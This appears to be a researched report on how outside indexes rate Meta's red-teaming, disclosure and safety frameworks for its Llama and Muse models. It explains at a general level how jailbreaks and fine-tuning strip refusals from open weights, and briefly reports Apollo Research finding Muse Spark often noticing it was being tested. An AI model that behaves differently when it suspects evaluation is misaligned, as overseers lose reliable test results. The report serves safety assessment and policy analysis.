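# Outside ratings of Meta's red-teaming and safety practices for open-weights models

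## What Meta releases, how it tests, and what outsiders can see

Meta develops large AI models and has given many of them away. From 2023 to 2025 these were the Llama models, which write text and code. A newer family, Muse, followed in 2026. Several outside groups have tried to judge how carefully Meta tests its models and how much it discloses about them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Transparency Index), led by Stanford researchers, scores disclosure out of 100. The AI Safety Index (the Safety Index), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, gives companies letter grades decided by a panel of experts. Academic researchers and policy analysts have also asked whether Meta's tests suit models that anyone can copy.

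Meta gives away model weights, also called parameters, which are the billions of numbers that are set in training and turn a prompt into an answer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the model has open weights, and anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware and change it. People can use a closed model only through the developer's products or paid access. Meta usually calls its open-weights releases "open source", although its licences set conditions, such as commercial terms for Muse.

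OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep their strongest models closed. According to Fortune (2026), Meta took a different course with the first Llama in February 2023, but a later mix of open and closed releases blurred its commitment to open models. Meta released Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant, as a closed model in April 2026. Muse Glimmer, released in August, was Meta's first open model in more than a year, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On 15 October, it published the weights of Muse Spark Open. A grade for Meta may therefore be based on an open model in one year and a closed one in the next.

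### What a download leaves behind

Before releasing a model, developers try to make it misbehave so that they can find its weaknesses before others do, a practice called red-teaming. A specialist may write trick questions by hand, or a program may generate thousands of them. The developer then adds safeguards to keep the model from giving harmful help. Some are refusals trained into the model. Others work outside the model, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and bans on abusive accounts.

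In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, Meta judged that Muse Spark without safeguards likely reached its "high risk" category for chemical and biological weapons. With the safeguards on, the Meta AI assistant refused 98% of the requests in BioTIER, a test built from questions that could support work on biological weapons. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) lists several safeguards behind such refusals: filtering of the training data, safety training, guardrails in the product and automated monitoring of live traffic. The preparedness report adds systems that detect and deter persistent misuse.

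If Meta published the weights of the same model, the release would include the first two layers, because training has already built them into the weights. The model would still tend to refuse, and it would still lack whatever the data filters had kept out of its training. The guardrails and monitoring are separate software on Meta's servers, so they would not apply to someone running the model at home.

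One difference between an open release and a closed one is that the developer cannot recall an open release. Outside testers hired to attack Muse Spark, a closed model, found a handful of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a refusal. Meta fixed most of them in the assistant before launch, and it could fix any discovered later for every user. After an open release, Meta can publish a corrected version, but existing copies of the old one will still work.

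The developer also can't monitor or ban users. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters but runs on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Several cloud companies rent out access to the model and can monitor their own customers, but nobody has to use them. Downloaders can also add filters, which help businesses prevent unwanted chatbot output, but a user with bad intentions will leave them off.

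Finally, others can fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples than the original training used. Meta encourages developers to do this, for example to adapt a model to legal work or to a language it handles badly. Fine-tuning can also weaken both of the protections that travel with the file, by eroding the model's trained refusals and by teaching it dangerous skills or knowledge that data filtering left out. In its own tests, Meta sometimes fine-tunes a "helpful-only" version that refuses nothing, to see what the model can do.

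### Meta's account of its own testing

Meta described its red-teaming in some detail when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) reports that more than 350 employees, contractors and outside vendors took part, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They asked the models about crime, trafficking, drugs, unqualified medical advice and many other topics, and varied their attacks with hypothetical questions, misspellings and long conversations. The team also tested whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and called those findings marginal.

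Meta reported one measure of progress, the average number of prompts per tester per hour that drew a response that broke the rules. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, it fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds of attack and retraining. This is a real improvement against people typing prompts, but it measures only the trained refusals as Meta shipped them, not how well they hold up once someone fine-tunes the model.

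Meta published its next long account of its testing in July 2024 with Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues described a red team of experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning and content rules, with specialists for particular languages and regions. The team found that risky behaviour emerged more easily over several turns of conversation, for instance when a user escalated step by step from a harmless request or presented a harmful one as role-play.

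The same paper reported two uplift studies, which compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. This measures risk more directly than counting refusals does. In the cyberattack study, 62 Meta employees volunteered, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and the 405-billion-parameter model. Neither group did significantly better with the model.

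For chemical and biological weapons, pairs of participants spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring the agent to delivering it. Some pairs had no formal training and others had some. A control group used only the internet, while the rest also had a Llama model equipped with web search, document retrieval and code execution. Subject experts scored the plans, and again the researchers found no significant uplift. These are the most informative tests Meta published for any Llama model, but they have ordinary limits. Scoring a written plan doesn't show whether someone could carry it out, a modest effect could go undetected in a group of 62, and the results apply to that model with the tools of mid-2024.

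Meta published less documentation for Llama 4, released in April 2025, than for its predecessor. It released a blog post and a model card, a short document that describes a model's uses, limits and test results, but no research paper on the scale of the previous one. In the card, Meta named chemical and biological weapons, child safety and cyberattacks as areas of special attention. It described expert-designed evaluations and red-teaming in general terms, and concluded that the models did not plausibly enable catastrophic cyberattacks. It gave no account of uplift studies comparable to those of 2024, whose groups and procedures it had described. Readers therefore can't tell from the card whether Meta tested Llama 4 as thoroughly as its predecessor.

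### Three safety frameworks

By then Meta also had a safety framework, which is a company's published rules on which severe risks it tests for and what results would stop or limit a release. Meta had promised one in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges by AI companies.

The Frontier AI Framework, which Meta (2025) issued in February of that year, covered two areas: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological weapons. For each, Meta described catastrophic outcomes and "threat scenarios" that might lead to them, such as a small group with little skill succeeding at complex laboratory work. It then sorted models into three levels:

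- A moderate-risk model gives no significant uplift towards any scenario, and Meta may release it.
- A high-risk model gives significant uplift without enabling a whole scenario. Meta would keep it within a core research team unless mitigations brought the risk down to moderate.
- A critical-risk model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without this particular model. If Meta could not mitigate the risk, it would stop development.

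These levels applied to both open and closed releases. Meta committed to considering the planned form of release when it designed its tests, including how others might enhance the model, but set no separate test or stricter threshold for open weights. The framework's scope was also a little uncertain, because Meta applied it in the introduction to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, but in the glossary only to models that exceed them. Under the glossary's wording, the framework would not cover a model that trailed its rivals.

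Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this text in April 2026. It added a third risk area, loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, modify or shut down an AI system. The rules now apply to any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and to any model likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced ones.

According to the change log, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models, and "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for critical ones. The change for high-risk models is smaller than the labels suggest, because the first framework already let a model move down to moderate once mitigations worked. For critical models, the default shifted from halting work towards continuing it under conditions. Meta also made the framework stricter in one respect, by lowering the bar for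 calling a model high-risk. A model now qualifies if it could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which means it need only be a material factor.

Under this second framework, Meta tests models differently if it may release their weights, but the thresholds stay the same. For a closed model, Meta assumes an attacker who can send prompts. For open weights, it also considers attackers who can change the model's behaviour through further training. Before releasing weights, it commits to training the model in the dangerous subject to estimate how capable others could make it. In cybersecurity, for example, Meta rates a model "moderate or lower" if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each. A candidate for open release has to stay below 75% even after fine-tuning, or go on to harder tests.

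The rules on refusals are less specific. As an example of what it would accept from a model above moderate risk, Meta gives a rate of refusals or safe answers of at least 80% on BioTIER, and at least 40% under typical adversarial attacks. Meta may raise these figures where the form of deployment increases the risk, but it doesn't specify higher ones for open weights.

In both texts, Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with people who have textbooks, the internet "and existing AI models". By that measure, a new model will show little uplift if a comparable one is already public, no matter how dangerous the help both provide.

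Meta cited a third set of rules, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, when it released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. In the announcement, Meta said its evaluation under the framework covered "the most severe risks" and that the model met the thresholds for release. It did not list the risks or the thresholds there, but referred readers to a separate post and the model card, and said a full evaluation report would follow. A model that missed the thresholds would presumably not be released, since Meta calls them required. Meta acknowledged that open weights carry their own considerations and gave the model additional safety training for that reason. Two months earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had written that the board was adopting a structure to define safety criteria for future releases, according to SiliconANGLE. Meta did not say in the October announcement whether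 the new framework came out of that plan.

### The evidence open to outsiders

Most outside judgements of Meta start from the company's research papers, model cards, frameworks and preparedness reports. Such documents are easy to compare across companies, and the Transparency Index relies mainly on what companies disclose. But if a test is missing from them, readers cannot tell whether the company never ran it or ran it without writing it up. A framework also states only what a company intends to do, so outsiders need other evidence to learn whether the company followed it.

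Survey answers can fill some of the gaps. The Safety Index asks companies about internal practices, such as how employees can report safety concerns. Companies can decline to answer, and the panel usually cannot verify the answers it gets.

Tests on the released weights depend much less on what Meta reports. A researcher can download a Llama model, ask it the same dangerous questions before and after fine-tuning, and publish a result that others can repeat. Meta counts such independent inspection among the benefits of openness. But these results don't show how Meta tested the model before releasing it.

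Outsiders can send prompts to a closed model, but they are then testing the model and its filters together, under the company's terms and through an account the company can close. For deeper access, they need an invitation. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined Muse Spark as a third-party tester. Meta reported that Apollo found the highest rate of "evaluation awareness" it had yet observed, with the model often remarking that it was probably being tested. Only open weights let a researcher test the model itself, and retrain it, without the company's consent.

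## Stanford's transparency scores for Llama

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much each company tells the public about its flagship model, with one model judged per company in each edition. A foundation model is a large general model that people adapt to many uses. The three editions so far came out in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. Over that time Meta fell from first place to below average.

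### How the scoring works

The researchers set 100 indicators, and a company earns one point for each one it satisfies, with no half points. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into building the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, including risk tests and safeguards, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, including usage policies and incident reports. Each indicator comes with a sample answer and notes on what counts as enough disclosure. The sample answer for risk evaluation lists five kinds of harm and how often attacks succeeded for each.

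The team has changed how it collects evidence. The first edition, *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), used only public information that the team found itself. The team showed the ten developers their scores before publication, and eight contested some of them. In 2024 the team asked companies to write their own reports, which let the companies disclose new information. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), seven of the 13 companies, including Meta, wrote their own reports. The team compiled reports for the other six, using an AI agent to help search the companies' websites.

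Two team members then scored each answer separately. They agreed 89% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Every company had a week to give a first response to its provisional scores, and many then argued their case by email or in meetings. These exchanges raised the average score by almost ten points, so a final score depends partly on how much work a company puts into its answers.

### Meta's scores from 2023 to 2025

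Llama 2 scored 54 points on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023, the highest of the ten models rated, and the average was 37. Llama 2 was still Meta's flagship in 2024, and its score rose to 60. The average rose much more, to 58, as companies used their reports to publish new information. In 2025 Llama 4 scored 31, below the average of 40.69, and Meta ranked ninth of 13 companies. IBM ranked first with 95, the highest score in any edition. The Stanford centre that runs the Index has partnerships with IBM and Google, but Wan and colleagues say these did not affect the results.

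Meta scored 31 in 2025, the lowest of the six companies that appear in every edition of Stanford's index, behind AI21 Labs (66), Anthropic (46), Google (41), Amazon (39) and OpenAI (35). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) also ranks Meta last and OpenAI second to last, but Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts Meta fifth and OpenAI sixth. The 2025 paper also reports a score of 28 for Meta in one passage and a fall of 23 points in another. Both look like slips, because Meta's 100 indicator scores add up to 31, which also fits the published average.

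Changes to the Index caused some of Meta's 29-point fall. Only nine indicators stayed the same between 2024 and 2025. The team wrote 55 new ones, made the other 36 by changing, splitting or merging old ones, and raised the standard for several. The new list of companies affected the average and Meta's rank, but not its score. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so the method of collecting evidence doesn't explain the drop either.

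Score changes at the nine companies in both editions offer one way to estimate the effect of the new indicators. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic and Google each lost fewer than ten, and OpenAI lost 14. Only the French company Mistral lost more than Meta, and part of its fall came from switching to a closed flagship model. If the new indicators lowered Meta's score about as much as they lowered most of these companies' scores, they would account for perhaps five to ten of the 29 points Meta lost. This estimate is rough because new questions can suit one company better than another.

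Some of the losses are clearly Meta's own. Wan and colleagues name five things that Meta disclosed for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4:

- the instructions for people who create training data
- the stages of training
- the aim of each stage
- the number of chips used
- the kinds of behaviour the model should avoid

A company would normally put most of this in a technical report, a paper on how it built and tested a model. The list of behaviours, for example, came straight from the Llama 2 paper. Meta had not released a technical report for Llama 4 by December 2025, eight months after the model came out, and Wan and colleagues and Stanford HAI link the missing report to the lower score.

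The Index also never scored a Llama 3 model. The comparison between the scores of 60 and 31 therefore skips Llama 3.1, for which Meta published its two uplift studies. Meta's disclosure about testing probably rose after the 2024 edition before it fell.

### What Meta disclosed about testing Llama 4

Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* sets out Meta's answer to each indicator, with a score and a reason. Eighteen of the indicators bear closely on red-teaming: five on risks, five on mitigations (the measures a company takes to reduce those risks), one on risk thresholds and seven on monitoring after release. Meta earned four of the 18 points. It gave some answer to seven of the indicators:

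| Indicator | Meta's answer | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks considered | The model card's passage on weapons, child safety and cyberattacks | 1 | It names the risks |
| Results of risk tests | The review process in the Frontier AI Framework | 0 | It describes a process but gives no results |
| Mitigations added in later training | "The right level of safety data at each stage", plus the Llama Guard 4 filter | 0 | The first is too vague, and the filter is a separate model |
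| Which mitigation addresses which risk | The hazard categories that Llama Guard 4 detects | 0 | The filter is a separate model |
| Risk thresholds | The Frontier AI Framework | 1 | It discloses thresholds |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | Meta's bug bounty programme | 1 | It covers the Meta AI assistant |
| Process for reporting flaws | The same programme | 1 | Its terms set rules for reporting and publishing flaws |

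Meta left the other 11 blank and scored zero on all of them. On risks, it did not name any outside groups that tested Llama 4 before release, say how many contractors evaluated it, or publish code and prompts that would let others repeat its risk tests. On mitigations, it did not give results from before and after applying them, provide a way to repeat such a comparison, or explain how it protects weights from theft. On monitoring, it gave no policy on legal action against good-faith researchers, no procedure for reporting security incidents or misuse, no information about evaluations with governments, and no summary of user feedback.

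The reviewers wanted to know what Meta had done to the model itself, and Meta answered with one general phrase. They did not count Llama Guard here, although Meta offers the filter to developers and earned points for it elsewhere in the report. The distinction matters for open weights because people who download the model can leave the filter out.

These zeros reflect gaps in Meta's documents and don't show that Meta skipped the work. Under the scoring rules, Meta would have earned the point on outside testing by saying that there had been none, so a company that did no outside testing could outscore one that tested thoroughly but didn't disclose it. A statement that the company does nothing would also earn the point for contractors, theft prevention, legal protection for researchers and work with governments.

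In 2023, Llama 2 scored 57% on risks and 60% on mitigations, compared with 20% and zero for Llama 4. The categories differ slightly because the 2025 risk indicators incorporate older ones on limitations and trustworthiness and add two on outside evaluation. No developer in 2023, including Meta, offered an outside or repeatable assessment of how well its mitigations worked. Still, the Llama 2 paper reported how often testers got the model to break its rules before and after rounds of retraining, which is close to what the 2025 indicator on the effect of mitigations requires. Meta supplied nothing similar for Llama 4.

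Meta was not unusual in withholding some of this information. According to Wan and colleagues, only four of the 13 companies published the results of risk tests at release, and only IBM made its tests repeatable. But eight companies, including DeepSeek, listed the mitigations they had trained into their models. DeepSeek releases open weights and did not write a report for the Index.

### Open weights and disclosure

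The five companies with open flagship models still score higher on average in 2025 than the eight with closed ones, at 50 points to 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that lead. The other three open developers, Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, average 30.

| Company | Flagship model | Total | Risks | Mitigations | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
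| Writer | Closed | 72 | 40% | 40% | 86% |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 60% | 60% | 71% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 60% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's and Meta's overall scores are only four points apart, but the companies disclose different things. Meta scored 75% on basic information about the model, such as its size and design, while OpenAI scored zero. OpenAI did far better on risks and mitigations. The pattern makes sense because publishing a model's weights and the code to run them reveals its size and design, but not how the company tested it.

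### Does the Index reward paperwork?

About a week after the index's first edition, four researchers who work on open models criticized its whole approach. *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (Lambert, Gyges and colleagues, 2023) argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. In the full critique, published on the blog of the open-model research group EleutherAI, they calculated that access to weights and training data was worth only three points in 100. OpenAI had scored 48 for GPT-4 while revealing almost nothing about how it built the model. They said a large company could raise its score by hiring people to write a document for each indicator, whether or not its practices improved. They also thought many of the questions made no sense for a model that people download, because its developer can't see who uses it.

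The critics had a stake because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, one of the open models in the Index, or belonged to institutions involved in it. They rescored BLOOM-Z at 85, while no model in the published edition scored above 54. They also corrected an early version of their post, which had overlooked the point for releasing weights.

In correspondence that the critics quote, the Index team replied that releasing weights helps a developer earn points on six indicators, including those for access, version numbers and a log of changes. The critics answered that GPT-4 had earned five of the six even though its weights had not been released. The critics seem right on this narrow point, because if a closed model can earn five of the points, only the sixth rewards openness.

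The 2025 edition addresses some of these complaints. Vague descriptions of what a model can do no longer earn a point, and a company that claims others can repeat its tests must publish the code and prompts. A developer can now also earn points by stating that it has no data on a topic, such as which outside products use its model. This removes a penalty for open models, though it also means that one sentence can earn a point. Meta did not include such a statement.

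Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high on average as those that did not. Wan and colleagues attribute this mainly to facts that only the companies could supply, but add that the companies that declined to write one may be more secretive anyway. Meta scored lowest of the seven companies that wrote their own reports, partly because of how it presented its answers. For example, it reported 7.38 million hours of chip time at 700 watts per chip, which works out to roughly 5,200 megawatt-hours, but it got no point for energy use because it had not stated the total.

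Meta's openness earned it one point from Stanford CRFM for the weights themselves, another because researchers who can download a model don't need free credits to use it, and a third because they can see all of the model's output, including any working before the final answer. The reviewers did not accept Meta's similar argument that anyone could measure the model's speed on the published weights. A reader who sides with the critics might give Meta that point and several more for openness, but its scores on risks and mitigations would still be low because those indicators cover what Meta did before the release.

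## The Future of Life Institute's safety grades for Meta

The Transparency Index gives companies points for disclosing facts, whatever those facts are. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, a panel of experts judges how good a company's practices look on the available evidence. The panel considers much more than testing, including military contracts and the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute has published four editions since late 2024. In the first, Meta received an F, scoring 0.65 points and ranking last of six companies. In the fourth, published in July 2026, it received a D+, scoring 1.32 points and ranking fourth of nine.

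### How the panel reaches a grade

Staff at the institute choose the indicators, and the 2026 edition has 37 in six domains. Staff gathered model cards, research papers, news reports and test results up to 3 June, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Meta was one of five companies that answered. Staff then summarised the evidence for each company on each indicator.

Seven outside experts read these summaries and gave each company one letter grade per domain, not per indicator. Under the guidance on the grading sheets, a C in risk assessment, for example, means partial assessments with "little external input", and a D means fragmented ones with weak methods and no external review. Each reviewer decided how much each indicator counted, and not every reviewer graded every domain.

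The institute converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores. It keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers broadly agreed on a D+ or were divided.

The table compares Meta's two latest results. The earlier result comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which shares 35 indicators with the 2026 edition.

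| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |
| **Overall grade** | D | D+ |
| **Score** | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| **Rank** | 6th of 8 | 4th of 9 |

Converting Meta's six letter grades for 2026 back into numbers gives an average of 1.05, not 1.32. The institute appears to round each score down to a letter, so a D+ covers scores from 1.3 to just under 1.7, and an F covers those below 0.7. Other results fit this reading. For example, the AI company xAI got an F for an overall score of 0.65, although that is much closer to a D- (0.7). With rounding down, Meta's six letters are compatible with any overall score from 1.05 to just under 1.47. A domain's letter can therefore change after a tiny change in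 its score, or stay the same after a change of 0.3.

Meta would have climbed to fourth place even if its score had not improved. In December, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai were just ahead of it, with 1.17 and 1.12 points, but both had dropped below 0.9 by July. The rise in Meta's score is better evidence of a change than the rise in its rank. The other seven companies in both editions all scored lower in July than in December, so the panel had not simply become more generous.

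### The panel's view of Meta's testing

In risk assessment, reviewers credited Meta with more internal and external evaluations than before. The evidence came mostly from Meta's preparedness report on Muse Spark. The Future of Life Institute also looks at elicitation, which is how hard testers try to draw out a model's full capabilities. For hacking exercises, Meta gave Muse Spark a command line and a standard set of attack software, and allowed up to 30 attempts at some challenges. For biology, it tested a version that refused no requests. It ran the most sensitive biological tests without outside tools, so those results are a lower bound on what the model could do.

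Eight outside firms took part in testing Meta's model before release. Scale AI tested whether it resisted harmful requests, Handshake AI tried to jailbreak it, Irregular examined its hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for deception. Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design worked on biological risks. The deepest access Meta offered was to a version without trained refusals or filters. The testing finished before Meta used the model widely inside the company, whereas OpenAI's outside testers finished after OpenAI had begun wide internal use of its own model.

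Meta did not specify whether these firms had financial ties to it or could publish their findings freely. The question of financial ties matters particularly for Scale AI, which is described as "Meta-backed" in the institute's evidence on military work.

The evidence sheets list no uplift study for Muse Spark and no independent review of Meta's evaluations. None of the nine companies had either for its flagship model. Still, Meta had the experience to run an uplift study, since it had done two on Llama 3.1.

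Reviewers also faulted Meta for not testing for manipulation, which is a model's ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour by unfair means. Meta did test for social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving away information or access. The evidence sheet lists the same lack of manipulation tests for OpenAI, which led the domain with a C+, so this omission explains little of the gap between Meta's D+ and the leaders' grades.

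The institute's summary also praises Meta for a third practice, bug bounties that cover catastrophic risks. This praise looks too generous given the evidence sheet, which describes a programme for the Meta AI assistant that is restricted to privacy and security problems, such as extracting training data. Rewards range from $500 to $30,000, and Meta had not updated the programme since releasing Muse Spark. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, offered up to $35,000 and $25,000 respectively for jailbreaks that work across a range of dangerous biological questions.

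### The panel's view of Meta's framework

Meta's highest grade was a C- for its safety framework. Reviewers praised its "strong threat modeling", the analysis of how someone could use a model's help to cause a disaster. Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new scenarios and applies four tests to them. A scenario must be plausible, catastrophic, currently impossible without general-purpose AI, and likely to cause harm that is immediate or impossible to remedy. One reviewer objected that the framework "narrows what counts as in-scope risk", and the third test does exclude disasters that people could already cause by other means.

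The panel also criticised Meta for not disclosing thresholds and for treating chemical and biological risks inadequately. The institute assesses frameworks with a scheme from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. Under this scheme, a company should require a model's safeguards to meet a set standard if the model scores above a set level on a dangerous task.

The criticism is accurate for chemical and biological weapons, where Meta gives an example of an acceptable refusal rate but no test score that would make safeguards necessary. It is too broad for cyberattacks, because Meta does publish such a score, a 75% limit on simple hacking exercises.

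Reviewers found no board power over release decisions either. Under Meta's framework, the Chief AI Officer approves deployments, with support from a Director of Alignment and Risk. The board oversees compliance, but the framework has no provision for it to block a release. At OpenAI, a board committee can reverse management's decisions. That power would be most useful before an open release, because Meta can't undo one. Meta's framework also includes no internal or external audit, and the institute recommended adding one.

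The institute's last major complaint is that Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations", which it treats as the loss of the framework's only firm commitment to halt. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind of similar retreats. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, makes a stronger claim in a comment the institute published, saying that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. That overstates Meta's text, which still requires the company to apply mitigations before it deploys a high-risk model.

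### A grade for a closed model

When the earlier editions appeared, Meta's leading models were all open-weights Llamas. In July 2026 the panel graded Muse Spark, which was closed. The difference directly affects one indicator, which covers whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute recorded Meta's flagship weights as "protected" and noted that Llama 4 had no tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning protections built to survive retraining. It recorded that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, whose flagships were open, also lacked such safeguards. Meta's entry would probably have matched theirs if the panel had graded an open model.

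This indicator cannot have directly raised Meta's overall grade by much. It belongs to the current harms domain, where Meta fell from D+ to D-. If reviewers weighted the domain's nine indicators equally, even a jump from F to A on this one would add only about 0.07 to the overall score.

Meta's grades rose in the domains of risk assessment, frameworks, governance and information sharing. Meta had published a new framework and a far more detailed report for Muse Spark than for Llama 4, and it could have done both for an open model. The rise therefore seems to reflect better documentation more than the decision to keep the model closed. But the tests behind the rise concern a model protected by Meta's own filters and monitoring, and the grade does not cover Muse Spark Open, which came out four months after the evidence cutoff.

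Closing the model also left the panel with less evidence. The current harms domain includes four sets of safety tests run by outside researchers, which measure behavior such as refusing dangerous requests and resisting pressure to lie. Results were "not available" for Muse Spark on all four, though anyone could have run the tests if the weights had been downloadable. Each of the other eight companies had scores on every set.

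Reviewers thus gave Meta a D- in this domain without those measurements. One cited its record on children's safety, including a $375 million jury verdict against it in New Mexico, which concerned the safety of Meta's platforms rather than its language models. New Mexico also alleged that Zuckerberg had approved letting minors use romantic and sexual chatbots. A Meta spokesman said this was a flawed picture based on cherry-picked documents. Safety incidents and military use were new indicators in 2026, which may explain part of the fall from D+.

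The evidence sheets sometimes mix up Meta's models. A privacy row lists the weights of Meta's flagship model as available for private hosting, which contradicts the fine-tuning entry, and Muse Spark's watermark entry is about Llama 4. These errors look like leftovers from earlier editions. They probably had little effect on the grades, but they make it less certain that every reviewer had the same model in mind.

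Of the 37 indicators, 11 closely concern testing and release decisions: six on risk assessment, four on frameworks and one on fine-tuning. Another four are sets of outside tests that show how a finished model behaves. The remaining 22 cover subjects such as company structure, user privacy, lobbying and plans for AI that exceeds human abilities.

Some of the other graded areas are indirectly relevant to testing. Reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. Outsiders are less likely to hear about a skipped test if employees are afraid to mention it. Still, the D+ for risk assessment and the C- for the framework are more informative about testing than the overall grade.

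### How far to trust the method

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that relying on companies' own documents has limits, including that poor disclosure is hard to tell from poor practice. This weakens the comparison between Llama 4 and Muse Spark, because a company that tested both models equally well but wrote a proper report only for the second would still have improved its score. The institute leaves out how well companies protect their weights from theft because they rarely disclose it.

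The panel also changes between editions. It had eight members in December and seven in July, after two left and one joined. If every member graded every domain, and the two who left had each graded Meta a full letter below their colleagues, replacing them with one reviewer who shared the majority's view would have raised Meta's score by 0.25, slightly more than the actual rise of 0.22. There is no evidence that this happened, and the other companies' falling scores count against it, but outsiders can't check because individual grades are confidential.

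The institute is also a campaigning organisation, and some of its indicators reflect that. Those under information sharing include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. Answering the survey does at least provide information, but endorsing the statement is a political position, and a company could reject it while publishing every test it runs.

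With equal weights, these two indicators together could change the overall score by at most 0.13 points. That is small compared with the 0.69-point gap between Meta and third-placed Google DeepMind, but not compared with Meta's gain since December. Some panel members are campaigners too. David Krueger, for instance, initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur leads a group that advocates regulation. The institute says it chose members without conflicts of interest, and accepts that their backgrounds shape their judgements.

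Another indicator in the same domain is whether a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of meeting duties under European law. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. The code has more to do with testing than the superintelligence statement does. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model has already been shown to be comparably safe or no evaluator can be found. They also agree to give evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Meta gave outside testers similar access to Muse Spark without signing, but did not promise it for later models.

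The Safety Index draws on two other projects that assess companies' safety practices, so neither is a fully independent second opinion. SaferAI publishes its own ratings of companies' safety frameworks, which it updated in July 2026. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assesses what companies do to avert catastrophic risks and was last updated in September 2025. SaferAI supplied the indicators for the Index's frameworks domain and shared the evidence behind its own ratings, but the institute's panel did the grading.

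The institute took a list of companies' safety research from AI Lab Watch and extended it to May 2026. The list has nine publications for Meta, compared with 40 for Google DeepMind and 46 for Anthropic. SaferAI and the panel applied much the same criteria to the same documents, so if both find Meta's thresholds vague, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

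## Whether Meta's red-teaming suits models anyone can download

The Transparency Index and the Safety Index apply much the same criteria to open and closed models. Some researchers and analysts think open models should face a harder test, because anyone who downloads one can choose which of its protections to keep.

### The argument for testing without safeguards

Red-teamers usually send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies, as Meta's testers did with Llama 2. That count is a poor guide to how a downloaded model will behave once someone has removed its refusals. How much harm that person can do depends on what information the model can provide and how well it carries out tasks. By this argument, a developer should measure what the model can do when it refuses nothing, and use the results to decide whether to publish the weights.

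Analysts writing about open models in general for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point argue that a model's capability limits how much it could help a terrorist, while its guardrails and disposition determine how much of that help it offers. They think people can probably remove the guardrails from every open model, so a developer that misjudges a release may be unable to undo the mistake.

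FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, has applied similar reasoning to Llama. Its paper *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* compares how models respond to harmful requests with and without safeguards. In tests of Llama 3 models, the difference grew with model size. If that pattern holds more widely, refusal rates are least informative for the largest models, which also tend to be the most capable.

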